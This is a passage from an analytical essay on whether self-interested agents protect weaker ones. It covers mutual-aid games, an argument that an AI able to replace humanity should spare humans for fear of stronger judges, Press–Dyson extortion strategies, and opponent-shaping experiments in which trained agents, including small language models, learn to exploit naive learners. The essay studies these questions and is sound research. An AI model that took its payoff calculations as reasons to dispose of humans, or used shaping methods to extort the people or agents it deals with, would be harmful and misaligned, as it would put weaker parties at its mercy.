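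The threshold measures how exposed a contributor must be to inactivity before it gains from protecting inactive agents. Eriksson argues that the vulnerability objection is instead about the recipients, and what happens to them as the fraction of time they are inactive approaches 1. An agent that is always inactive gives the others nothing in return for what they share with it. If contributors can identify the permanently inactive agents, they would be better off sharing with everyone except them, because the same resources would be divided among fewer agents.

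The size of this incentive is easier to see in the game that Vanderschraaf's game builds on. Sugden first used that earlier game to model collections for sick workmates in British working-class communities before the welfare state. In each period, one randomly chosen worker falls sick and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers contribute only for colleagues in good standing. A worker loses good standing by skipping a required contribution and regains it by making the next one. To represent Vanderschraaf's idea, Sugden adds a few workers who fall sick as often as anyone but can never contribute, and who always remain in good standing.

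Suppose two of ten workers can never contribute, and each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick worker. An able worker falls sick in one period out of ten and then receives seven contributions, worth 21 in total, or an average of 2.1 per period. If the collection covers everyone, an able worker contributes in nine periods out of ten and gains a net 1.2 per period on average. If it covers only the able, the worker contributes in seven periods out of ten and gains a net 1.4. With no collection, everyone gets 0.

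So the able workers gain from a scheme that includes the two vulnerable workers, but they gain slightly more from one that excludes them. If five of the ten workers could never contribute, an inclusive scheme would still leave the able workers better off than no scheme, but if six could never contribute, the able workers would gain nothing from it.

Both schemes are also stable once they exist. At δ = 0.9, a worker who skips one contribution under the inclusive scheme saves 1 but loses at least 1.89 on average, because they might fall sick in the next period without good standing. The loss is the same whether or not the colleague who went without could ever have returned the favour.

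Eriksson considers the reply that justice as mutual advantage need only show that self-interested agents *can* agree to include the vulnerable, not that they *will*. Eriksson answers that agents who choose 1.2 over 1.4 aren't acting from self-interest, and neither are agents who agree to punish those who exclude the vulnerable. The first claim seems right to me only for agents choosing a rule together.

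Once an inclusive scheme is in place, a worker who refuses to help a vulnerable colleague loses more than the refusal saves, so self-interest favors helping. The danger for the vulnerable is that the able workers will change the scheme together, as two strong agents might when a norm protects a weaker third agent.

Self-interest can maintain the inclusive scheme even though it would not have created it. Sugden suggests that mutual aid grows out of tacit agreements between pairs, such as two farmers who help with each other's harvest, and nobody would make such an agreement with a partner who can never help. Sugden therefore denies that the able and the vulnerable have a relationship of mutual advantage, even in the stable inclusive scheme. But once the able have a scheme, it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute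 if they can". Workers may also think it inhumane to turn away colleagues who fail the entry requirement through no fault of their own.

The inclusive scheme is safer if it is hard to find out who will never contribute. In the example, that knowledge is worth at most 0.2 a period to an able worker, so the able will leave the vulnerable in the scheme if checking takes more than that. Eriksson thinks something similar may explain humans' intuition that they should share with the vulnerable. Over evolutionary time, keeping track of who was permanently disabled and who was only ill or injured may not have been worth the attention. This is weaker as a defence of the theory, because Eriksson also observes that people today can usually tell the difference quite easily.

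Other philosophers have tried to show that the vulnerable contribute after all. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a town with ramps, for instance, and rehabilitation enables some people to contribute. But self-interested agents would build the ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the building work. Another suggestion is that vulnerable people contribute love to those who care for them. Eriksson replies that a person's survival would then depend on how loved a provider feels, and the provider could mistreat that person without losing anything. A third is that anyone can contribute by obeying the law, but self-interested agents will reward obedience only from people whose disobedience would do some damage. Each proposal takes only some people out of the vulnerable group.

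Eriksson's more general complaint is that a suitable system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among self-interested agents. The standing rule protects the permanently inactive because its author included them, and an otherwise identical rule could leave them out. Vanderschraaf comes close to conceding the point by concluding that the theory's real problem is that it threatens to include too much. Without a Contribution Requirement, it might also require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. The theory therefore gives a creature little assurance of protection, since the same creature could be included or excluded depending on which rule its group happens to have.

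### Possible, guaranteed or likely

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three objections to justice as mutual advantage, and how much Vanderschraaf's game achieves depends on which one it has to meet. One objection is that justice as mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable. The game refutes this by providing an example of a stable rule that does protect them, since a single example is enough.

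Another critic objects that the protection is merely contingent. Van Schoelandt grants that the theory can't guarantee protection, and thinks its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The game doesn't answer the objection, and neither would more examples of stable inclusive rules, because they only describe some situations in which agents would show concern for the vulnerable. The critic holds that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every situation where it applies.

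The remaining critic says that protection is unlikely. This objection matters most for predicting how self-interested agents will behave, and Van Schoelandt treats it as a matter for research into what makes inclusion more or less likely. The worked examples suggest that inclusion is more likely if contributors often become inactive themselves, if the permanently inactive are few and hard to identify, and if the group already has an inclusive rule and finds it difficult to coordinate on another.

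Self-interest can protect temporarily weak agents more easily than permanently weak ones. Van Schoelandt gives the example of sleeping people, who can neither contribute nor retaliate. Hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice while they sleep. Everyone sleeps, so everyone gains from a rule that protects sleepers. An artificial agent that never goes offline, or has a backup that takes over when it does, would not have that reason to support such a rule.

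Van Schoelandt points out that receiving the benefits of justice is different from having a claim to them. In the workers' scheme, an able worker helps a vulnerable colleague to stay in good standing with the other able workers. If those workers agreed to waive the duty to help, then under the theory, the colleague would have no grounds for complaint.

### A chain of ever stronger agents

Another argument from self-interest requires only that the strong might meet someone stronger, not that they expect ever to be inactive. Writers on advanced AI and on alien civilisations have proposed several forms of it, all based on something like the rule that an agent should treat a weaker one as well as that one treated those weaker still. The rule protects the weakest agents because they have had no one weaker to harm.

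Suppose A comes across B, which can't resist. A gets 2 if it spares B and 3 if it takes from B, while B gets 2 or 0. Later, with probability p, A meets an agent C that is as far above A as A is above B. If C spares A, A gets 2, and if C takes from A, A gets 0. When C follows the rule, A's prospects are:

sparing B: 2 + δp × 2

taking from B: 3 + δp × 0

Sparing B gives up 1 now in exchange for 2 later, discounted by δ and by the chance that C never appears. It pays if 2δp ≥ 1, which means that

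δp ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, sparing B is worth at least as much as taking only if the chance of meeting someone stronger is at least about 56%. If that chance is 90%, sparing B is worth 3.62 and taking is worth 3.

The penalty in this condition comes from C and doesn't depend on B's own powers. When a victim had to defend itself, its protection depended entirely on the harm h that it could do to the taker, so an agent with an h of 0 had no protection. Vanderschraaf's argument failed because A could see that B would always be weak. That makes no difference here, because A was never relying on B for anything.

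The rule needs some repair before it works, however. Suppose A took from B, and C must now decide whether to take from A. If D, the next agent up, copies what it saw C do, C will lose by taking from A, for the same reason that A was supposed to lose by taking from B. C will therefore spare A. A can foresee this, so the threat no longer protects B. To restore the threat, D must treat taking from a guilty agent as innocent, just as Vanderschraaf's providers may refuse the guilty without becoming guilty themselves. C then gains 1 by punishing A, and D does not punish C for it. But D now needs to know what A did to B as well as what C did to A, and an agent further up needs an even longer record.

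### The strongest agent, hidden conduct and the selfish alternative

An agent that knows it is the strongest has no stronger agent to fear, so its p is 0 and the argument gives it no reason to spare anyone. If all the agents know the full ranking, the second-strongest can expect the strongest to take from it however it has behaved. It therefore gains nothing by restraint and takes from weaker agents too. The third-strongest can expect the same treatment from the second, and so on down the ranking. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels in the same way when both players know which round is the last. The argument therefore works only if agents at every level think it fairly likely that a stronger agent is still to come.

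Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that humans and any AI they build would have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect the norms of a "cosmic host", the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate in the cosmos as a whole. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

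Even if Bostrom is right that a host exists, p could be small, since the existence of a stronger agent somewhere doesn't imply that it will ever reach A. Bostrom allows that some regions may be physically inaccessible to every member of the host. He also says that some of the prudential reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a later, better-informed civilisation might no longer have. He compares this to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where agents who don't yet know their own position have selfish reasons to choose much as morality would require. This seriously weakens the argument as a protection against very capable agents, because they are the most likely to learn their own position.

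A second stronger agent is also of no use if it never learns what A did, or doesn't care. Let r be the chance that a stronger agent follows the rule, and o the chance that it finds out how A treated B. Sparing B then pays only if

δ × p × r × o ≥ 1/2.

The condition is the same whether stronger agents give an unknown record the benefit of the doubt or assume the worst, since A's conduct can change how they treat it only if they find out about it. The four factors multiply, so moderate doubts about each can greatly reduce the product. A spares B if all four are 0.9, which gives a product of 0.66, but takes if all four are 0.8, which gives 0.41.

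A stronger agent might not need to observe A's conduct if it can predict it. Bostrom suggests that members of the host could model how agents in remote places behave, then act on those models in places the agents care about. The variable o would then be the accuracy of the prediction. A could also learn something about r from its own choice. If A believes that stronger agents reason much as it does, its decision to spare B is some evidence that they will spare A. But this holds only to the extent that those agents are in a similar position to A, and an agent that knows it has nobody above it is in a different one.

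Because of the factor r, universal selfishness is stable too. If every stronger agent takes regardless of A's record, then r is 0, and A gets 3 by taking from B but only 2 by sparing it. Agents may therefore stay selfish even though nearly all of them would be better off in the cooperative equilibrium, contrary to what some advocates of the chain argument expect. With δ and p both at 0.9 and every act visible, A does better by sparing B only if it expects at least 62% of stronger agents to follow the rule. A few early adopters would lose by following it, and the selfish majority would have no reason to copy them. The rule could spread if many agents switched together, or if a designer built it into a large share of them from the start.

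### If sparing the weak takes very little

The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs in the example, in which A gives up a gain of 1 to protect 2. In general, A should spare B if δp is at least the gain from taking divided by what A stands to lose to someone stronger. If the gain is 0.01 and the potential loss is still 2, δp only has to reach 0.005.

Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, relies on this version. The *Epistle* is an open letter to future AI systems, adapted from a 2023 letter by other writers, and Chakrabarti hopes it will end up in those systems' training data. It asks an AI that could replace humanity to consider that powerful aliens might one day judge it by how it treated humans, and argues that even a small chance of this justifies the relatively small resources that human survival would require. The letter also addresses an AI that believes it is the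 strongest agent there is. Such an AI may create or send out other agents, and it can't fully control the distant ones because signals travel no faster than light. Their goals may drift from its own, and they may come to threaten it. By sparing its own creators, the AI would help establish a norm that might later protect it from its creations.

Lowering the stakes for the strong makes restraint much easier to justify, but it also limits what the weak can expect. An agent with a δp of 0.005 will give up at most 0.01 to protect a stake of 2. That might be enough to leave a weak population alive on a small share of the resources, which would be inclusion on poor terms. If that share became more valuable to the strong agent, the same calculation would favor taking it too.

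Relying on a very small chance of punishment is also a problem because stronger agents might reward the opposite conduct. If A thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting an agent that will punish it for taking from B, and a 1% chance of meeting one that will punish it for sparing B, the two cancel out. Bostrom gives some reason to take this seriously, suggesting that a host made up mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' intentions might prefer newcomers of the same kind. In the letter, Chakrabarti asks the reader to consider only the possibilities that favour humans, although some of these, such as aliens who dislike large changes to the universe, seem more natural than their opposites.

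Agents on the chain, like the able workers, could also do better by narrowing the rule. They might agree to ignore takings from agents at the very bottom, who can never judge anyone. Each would then get 3 instead of 2 whenever it met such an agent, and would lose nothing as long as it stayed above the line. The bottom agents' protection then comes from doubt about where the line is, since a far stronger agent might class an agent in the middle with those beneath it. The middle agent has more reason to worry when there are more levels and larger gaps between them.

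Even the full rule protects a weak agent only if that agent has behaved well. Under the repaired version, C may take from A without penalty once A has taken from B. Humans have not always treated weaker creatures well, as Chakrabarti admits to the letter's intended reader. Chakrabarti replies, in what the letter calls an inadequate answer, that humanity is a work in progress and that many people have opposed practices such as factory farming. An AI that applied the rule to humanity as a whole could find humanity guilty, and applying it to individuals would require a separate record for each of several billion people.

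## What does a more capable learner do to a less capable one?

In the examples so far, strong agents could do more harm than weak ones or had fewer agents above them. An agent can also have an advantage when both sides have the same payoffs and moves, if it can exploit how the other adapts. A learning agent's reward depends partly on its partner's moves, so the partner can influence what the agent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can lead the agent to cooperate on very unequal terms.

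### How extortion works

An extortion strategy makes full cooperation the other side's best reply and still keeps most of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of these strategies that need to remember only the last round. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), one of them cooperates with these probabilities:

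| What happened in the last round | Probability that the extorter cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the partner always cooperates. The extorter then switches to defecting after 2/13 of the rounds in which it cooperated, and back to cooperating after 7/26 of the rounds in which it defected. The switches balance when it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The partner gets 3 in those seven rounds and 0 in the other four, an average of 1.91. The extorter gets 3 in the seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 3.73.

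If the partner always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating for good, so both get 1. If the partner cooperates at random in half of the rounds, it gets 1.52 and the extorter gets 2.56. The partner scores highest by always cooperating, although this raises the extorter's score far more.

In each case, the extorter's gain above 1 is three times the partner's. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, but it also follows from counting the extorter's switches. Over a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. In units of 1/26, this means that

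4 × (share of rounds in which both cooperate) + 13 × (share in which only the extorter cooperates) = 7 × (share in which only the partner cooperates).

The extorter's payoff above 1, minus three times the partner's payoff above 1, is 2 − 6 = −4 when both cooperate, −1 − 12 = −13 when only the extorter does, 4 + 3 = 7 when only the partner does, and 0 when both defect. These are the same coefficients, so the balance of switches makes the average difference zero. The partner can change how often each outcome occurs, but the extorter's average gain above 1 remains three times the partner's.

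The extorter can choose a factor χ other than 3. Against a partner that cooperates fully, the average payoffs are

extorter: (2 + 13χ) / (2 + 3χ)

partner: (12 + 3χ) / (2 + 3χ).

A factor of 1 gives both sides 3, and one strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. A factor of 5 gives the extorter 3.94 and its partner 1.59. As the factor grows, the extorter's payoff approaches 4.33 and the partner's approaches 1, its security level. At that limit the partner has no reason to cooperate, so the extorter has to leave it more than 1.

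*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that most of the folk theorem's equilibria divide payoffs unequally. Press and Dyson showed that one player can impose such a division by itself, as long as the other player adapts to it.

### Who gives way to whom

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering that the other side might change too. They simulated ten such players against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. All ten improved in small steps until they cooperated fully, which gave the extorter its maximum score of 3.94. Press and Dyson have no proof that this always happens.

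A longer memory doesn't protect the partner. Against an opponent that remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy without one. The partner may do better if it realises that the extorter could back down. By refusing to cooperate, it lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73, so the extorter may then offer better terms. But if the extorter never changes its strategy, refusing only makes the partner worse off.

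The advantage therefore goes to the side that can commit to a strategy, whether or not it is the more intelligent one. A very simple program could extort a highly capable agent that had no way to change the program's behavior.

A weaker agent can also commit itself to a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which keeps the two average payoffs equal over a long game. An extorter with a factor of 3 holds its gains at three times the other side's. When it meets tit-for-tat, the gains must also be equal, so both are zero and each side gets the baseline payoff of 1. An extorter that can still adjust would do better to lower its factor to 1, because both sides then get 3 if they start by cooperating. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies to foster reciprocal fairness.

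Two extorters that meet also get 1 each, for the same reason. As extorters spread through a single population, they meet each other more often, which makes it hard for extortion to take over. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that the wider class that includes Press and Dyson's strategies is not evolutionarily stable and evolves into less coercive strategies. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion has significantly better prospects when the two players come from distinct populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it. A large platform's agents would be in a similar position if they dealt only with small sellers' agents, not with each other.

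People sometimes give in to extortion as well. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. They may have seen no point in trying to teach a program a lesson.

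### How much does a larger machine help?

Since an extorter needs to remember only one round, its advantage doesn't come from greater computing power. Economists studied the advantage of greater computing power separately. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much more complicated one player's strategies must be before that player gains anything.

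A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the other player's reply determines the next state. For example, cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting takes two states. Ben-Porath measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it.

The main result is about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Player I uses automata with n states and player II uses automata with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. Both can choose their automaton at random. The theorem states that if

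ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

then the value of the infinitely repeated game converges to the value of the single-round game. (The value is the average payoff that player I can guarantee and that player II can hold it to.) Every polynomial satisfies this condition, so a player with n² or even n¹⁰ states has no advantage in the limit. A second theorem says that the advantage becomes real when Q(n) exceeds exp(c × n × ln n) for some constant c. Player II can then hold player I to what player I could guarantee in a single round without randomising.

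In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if the two moves match and the other wins 1 if they differ. A player that randomises can guarantee an average of 0, but a predictable one can lose every round. In Ben-Porath's proof, the smaller player defends itself by drawing a random list of n moves and repeating it. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with n, and a moderately larger machine can do well against only a tiny fraction of them. A large enough machine can work out from the moves which automaton it faces and then beat it. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, later proved that winning all but finitely many rounds of such a game against every n-state automaton takes roughly 2ⁿ states, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100.

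Ben-Porath extends the main result to general two-player games. Under the same condition, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to the folk theorem set, so a moderate disadvantage in computing power doesn't lower the weaker player's security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a very large disadvantage doesn't lower it, because an automaton with a single state can always defect.

These theorems assume that each player can choose the best strategy its machine can run. Ben-Porath explicitly sets aside the difficulty of making that choice. For a learning agent, finding a good strategy is most of the problem, so the agent may do much worse than its computing power allows.

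### Shaping a naive learner

Researchers call a learner naive if it treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another learner will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first well-known method for doing this.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the total reward that agent 1 expects when θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that determine how each agent plays. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

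V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the next step it expects a naive partner to take toward a higher V₂. That step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects what pays for the partner. Agent 1 can therefore adjust θ₁ to steer the step. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when its partner cooperates more, and the partner will learn to do so if agent 1 rewards cooperation and penalises defection.

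In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two naive learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents, which take their partner's learning into account, learned to play tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent also got more reward than a naive learner. But LOLA looked only one learning step ahead, and its basic form needed access to the partner's policy parameters. Another version estimated these from the partner's moves.

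In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to shape how a partner learns over 100 of its learning steps. Their method, M-FOS, treats each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. The shaper chooses how to play the next episode, the partner plays and updates its strategy, and the shaper chooses again. The shaper is trained to maximize its total reward across all the episodes, so it can accept a poor episode now for a more cooperative partner later. It didn't need to know the partner's learning rule, although in the prisoner's dilemma it could see the partner's current strategy.

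M-FOS exploited naive learners almost as much as possible. It discovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategy by trial and error, and it learned to exploit LOLA agents too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that M-FOS scored higher against every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma than it would have through mutual cooperation. But in a more complicated coin-collecting game, it guided a naive partner toward cooperation that benefited both.

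Being shaped isn't necessarily worse for a naive learner than playing another naive learner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners that end up defecting against each other get 1 each, while one that gives in to an extorter with a factor of 3 gets 1.91. The weaker agent would then gain from being extorted, though only a third as much as the extorter.

### One language model shaping another

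A shaper can also push a learner well below its security level. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted methods like M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each was given a description of the game and replied with a single token for its move.

In a trial, the two copies played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every episode to raise its reward. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total over all five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Each trained pair then played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

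| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the partner could have guaranteed itself 1, its security level, by always defecting. It earned only 0.10 because it had learned to cooperate almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper earned 3.96, more than the 3.67 that Press and Dyson's formula gives as the maximum for an extorter with these payoffs. An agent's security level limits what it will accept only if it can find its best reply.

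At first, both players cooperated often. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and slowly reduced it further. By then the partner may have been trying defection too rarely to learn that it earned a higher reward, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both do very badly if neither swerves. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, so its partner had to learn to swerve. The matching pennies result is harder to reconcile with Ben-Porath's theory, in which two players with equally large machines average a payoff of 0. The players were copies of the same model, yet one lost almost every round because it had not learned to be unpredictable.

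Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode, and both still ended with 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that the shaper's advantage came from training across its partner's updates, although its own counts covered the whole trial rather than a single episode. The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 regardless of how cooperative its partner was at the start, and the partners that were initially most cooperative ended up with the least.

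The same ability can benefit the partner if the shaper has a different goal. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The partner then averaged 2.86, compared with 1 when no shaper was present. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. This moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, because cooperating then earns the shaper more even against a defector. A designer who wants a strong agent to treat a weak one fairly therefore has to do more than reward it for the total payoff.

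This experiment used one small model playing simple games without conversation. Much larger models may be harder to shape or better at shaping others. The shaping also required the learner to update its weights on its games with the shaper. A deployed model with fixed weights wouldn't be vulnerable in quite this way, but it may still adapt to what it sees during an interaction.

### When both sides can shape

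Shaping can lead to cooperation when both agents can do it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) studied "learning-aware" agents, which observe many episodes in a row and can therefore see how their partners change. In a simplified prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting.

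The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative. An extortion strategy rewards the opponent for cooperating, so when both sides use one, each has a reason to cooperate more.

Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could observe a partner learning and discover that its own behaviour affected that partner. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents had a reason to switch from defecting to extorting the naive learners, and then to cooperate when they faced each other. They therefore learned to cooperate with each other partly by extorting less capable agents.

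This account also explains why LOLA worked. A LOLA agent that looks only a few steps ahead in effect shapes a partner that still behaves much like another LOLA agent, and two such agents cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents look further ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. A new naive learner trained against one of the agents that looked 20 steps ahead ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

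The researchers got similar results with neural networks. Over a series of episodes, a learning-aware agent defected little at first and then exploited the cooperation it had encouraged. They also tested a two-player game in which the players collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each player earns more if the other does the cleaning, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Naive partners of learning-aware agents learned to clean significantly more than the learning-aware agents did, and to zap less. Yet these partners earned more than naive learners that played against agents trained with older methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples. Pairs of learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly than pairs trained with the older methods.

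Partners were unlabeled, so an agent had to infer from a partner's moves whether it was naive or learning-aware. Overall, the agents' behavior looks much like a selective norm, in which they show restraint toward partners that can shape other agents' learning and exploit those that can't. However, the main measurements of extortion come from agents trained only with naive partners, while those of cooperation come from agents trained in mixed groups. It is therefore somewhat uncertain how harshly an agent from a mixed group would treat the naive learners in it.

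### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues removed the built-in division between naive and learning-aware agents. In their mixed training, agents played half their games against fixed strategies and the rest against other learners. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Both players received 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1.

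During a game, each agent could use the record of moves to work out what kind of partner it had and adapt its play. Between games, training changed the agent's network. The researchers tried two training methods, a standard one called A2C and another called predictive policy improvement, which trained a network to predict how the game would continue and chose moves partly by simulating the next 15 rounds. Agents trained with either method came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds.

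Without the fixed strategies, the agents had no varied partners to adapt to and ended in mutual defection. They also defected when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start of a game which strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learner. This information prevented cooperation because the agents no longer needed to infer anything from their partner's moves, and an agent that doesn't adapt to those moves gives its partner no way to influence it.

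Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in separate steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's network, so that it could adapt during a game but not between games, and a new agent learned to extort it.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation during their games, and training then reinforced the change.
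4. They returned to the mixed training, which combines these pressures. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, adaptability makes them open to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

The steps gave less clear results with A2C. The A2C exploiter in the second step earned about 1.25 a round, more than it would have earned under mutual cooperation, but its irregular play looked more like a complicated trick than ordinary extortion. The exploiter trained with the other method earned about 0.9, slightly less than it would have earned under mutual cooperation. In the third step, pairs of A2C agents first moved toward cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection.

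Partway through the mixed training, the agents were becoming more cooperative with other learners, but they defected heavily once they had identified a fixed strategy that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. Those fixed strategies had the same moves and payoffs as everyone else, so they had as much power to punish as a learner did, but they didn't use it in a way that made cooperation worthwhile.

### What this suggests about unequal learners

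Cooperation emerged in these steps only when each agent could shape the other. An agent that could also learn between games extorted one that could adapt only within a game. This suggests that a large enough gap in learning ability would leave the less capable learner with poor terms even if the two had equal power to harm each other. This is an inference, because the experiment was designed to explain cooperation between equals and never varied the size of the gap.

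The inference matters for language models because many of them resemble the frozen agent. They adapt to the text they receive during an interaction, but their weights usually don't change until the developer releases an update. A firm that could run many practice negotiations against such a model could train its own agent to exploit the way the model adapts.

The frozen agent in the second step had trained only against fixed strategies, so it had never met a partner that was trying to influence it. It may have given in because it lacked that experience rather than because it had stopped learning. If so, a weaker agent might be safe after some training against extorters, even with its network frozen.

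To separate the two explanations, researchers could freeze an agent that had already learned to cooperate in the mixed training and train a new agent against it. If the new agent could still extort it, experience alone would not be enough protection. They could also repeat the third step with one agent learning at a tenth or a hundredth of the other's speed. If an agent's protection comes from its ability to shape its partner, the slower learner's share should fall as the gap widens. The results would also show whether the share falls steadily or drops suddenly at some point.

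A further test would put fast learners, slow learners and fixed strategies in the same population without labels. Researchers would need to report the payoffs of fast and slow learners separately and include some agents that always play tit-for-tat. If the tit-for-tat agents did better than the slow learners, a weaker agent would be safer following a simple, fixed rule than relying on a limited ability to adapt.

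## Does cooperation survive when learners have unequal resources or rewards?

A less capable learner can end up with a poor deal even when it has the same payoffs and moves as its partner. Agents can also differ in what they own, how much their work is worth to the group, and how much reward they get for the same outcome. These differences change how much an agent gains by defecting and how much its partners can withhold in response, so cooperation can fail even between agents that learn equally well.

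### Unequal contributors to a shared fund

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied a repeated game in which each of n players receives an endowment e every round and puts a fraction x of it into a shared fund. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity r and splits the fund equally among all n players. Player i's payoff in a round is

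u_i = (1/n) × (sum over all players j of r_j e_j x_j) + (1 − x_i) e_i.

Each player's productivity is between 1 and n, so a contribution raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own payoff. In a pair where both have a productivity of 1.6, a contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor gets 0.8 back.

Full cooperation means that everyone always contributes everything. Hauser and colleagues prove that this can happen in equilibrium if and only if every player i with an endowment satisfies

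(δ/n) × (sum over the other players j of r_j e_j) ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i.

The right side is what i gains by withholding its endowment once. The left side is what i loses in the next round if the others stop contributing, discounted by δ. This has the same form as the earlier condition δh ≥ 2, except that both the temptation and the penalty now depend on the players' resources, since richer players have more to withhold.

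In an online experiment, 203 pairs of people completed at least 20 rounds under one of five treatments. The table lists player 1 first. The lowest δ comes from the condition above, and the last two columns give Hauser and colleagues' results, with payoffs in tokens per round.

| Condition | Endowments | Productivity | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of endowments contributed | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
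| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 71.6, 71.7 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 78.8, 50.6 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 71.6, 72.2 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 84.2, 70.8 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 43.5, 79.5 |

Unequal endowments alone hurt cooperation. The rich player gains 15 tokens by withholding, and the poor player can withhold only 20 in response, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.75.

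Simulated learners did worse still under that condition. Hauser and colleagues had simulated players repeatedly compare their strategy with a random alternative and tend to switch if the alternative paid more. These players sometimes made mistakes, so permanent punishment couldn't sustain cooperation. Cooperation survived when they used a forgiving strategy called win-stay lose-shift, in which both players contribute nothing for one round after a breach and then start again. With unequal endowments, that round is a weak punishment for the rich player, who gets 80 when both contribute everything and 75 when neither contributes. The rich player therefore loses only 5 in the punishment round after gaining 15 from the breach. The simulated players failed to settle on cooperation under this condition and under misaligned inequality, but they cooperated substantially under the other three conditions.

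### When some inequality helps

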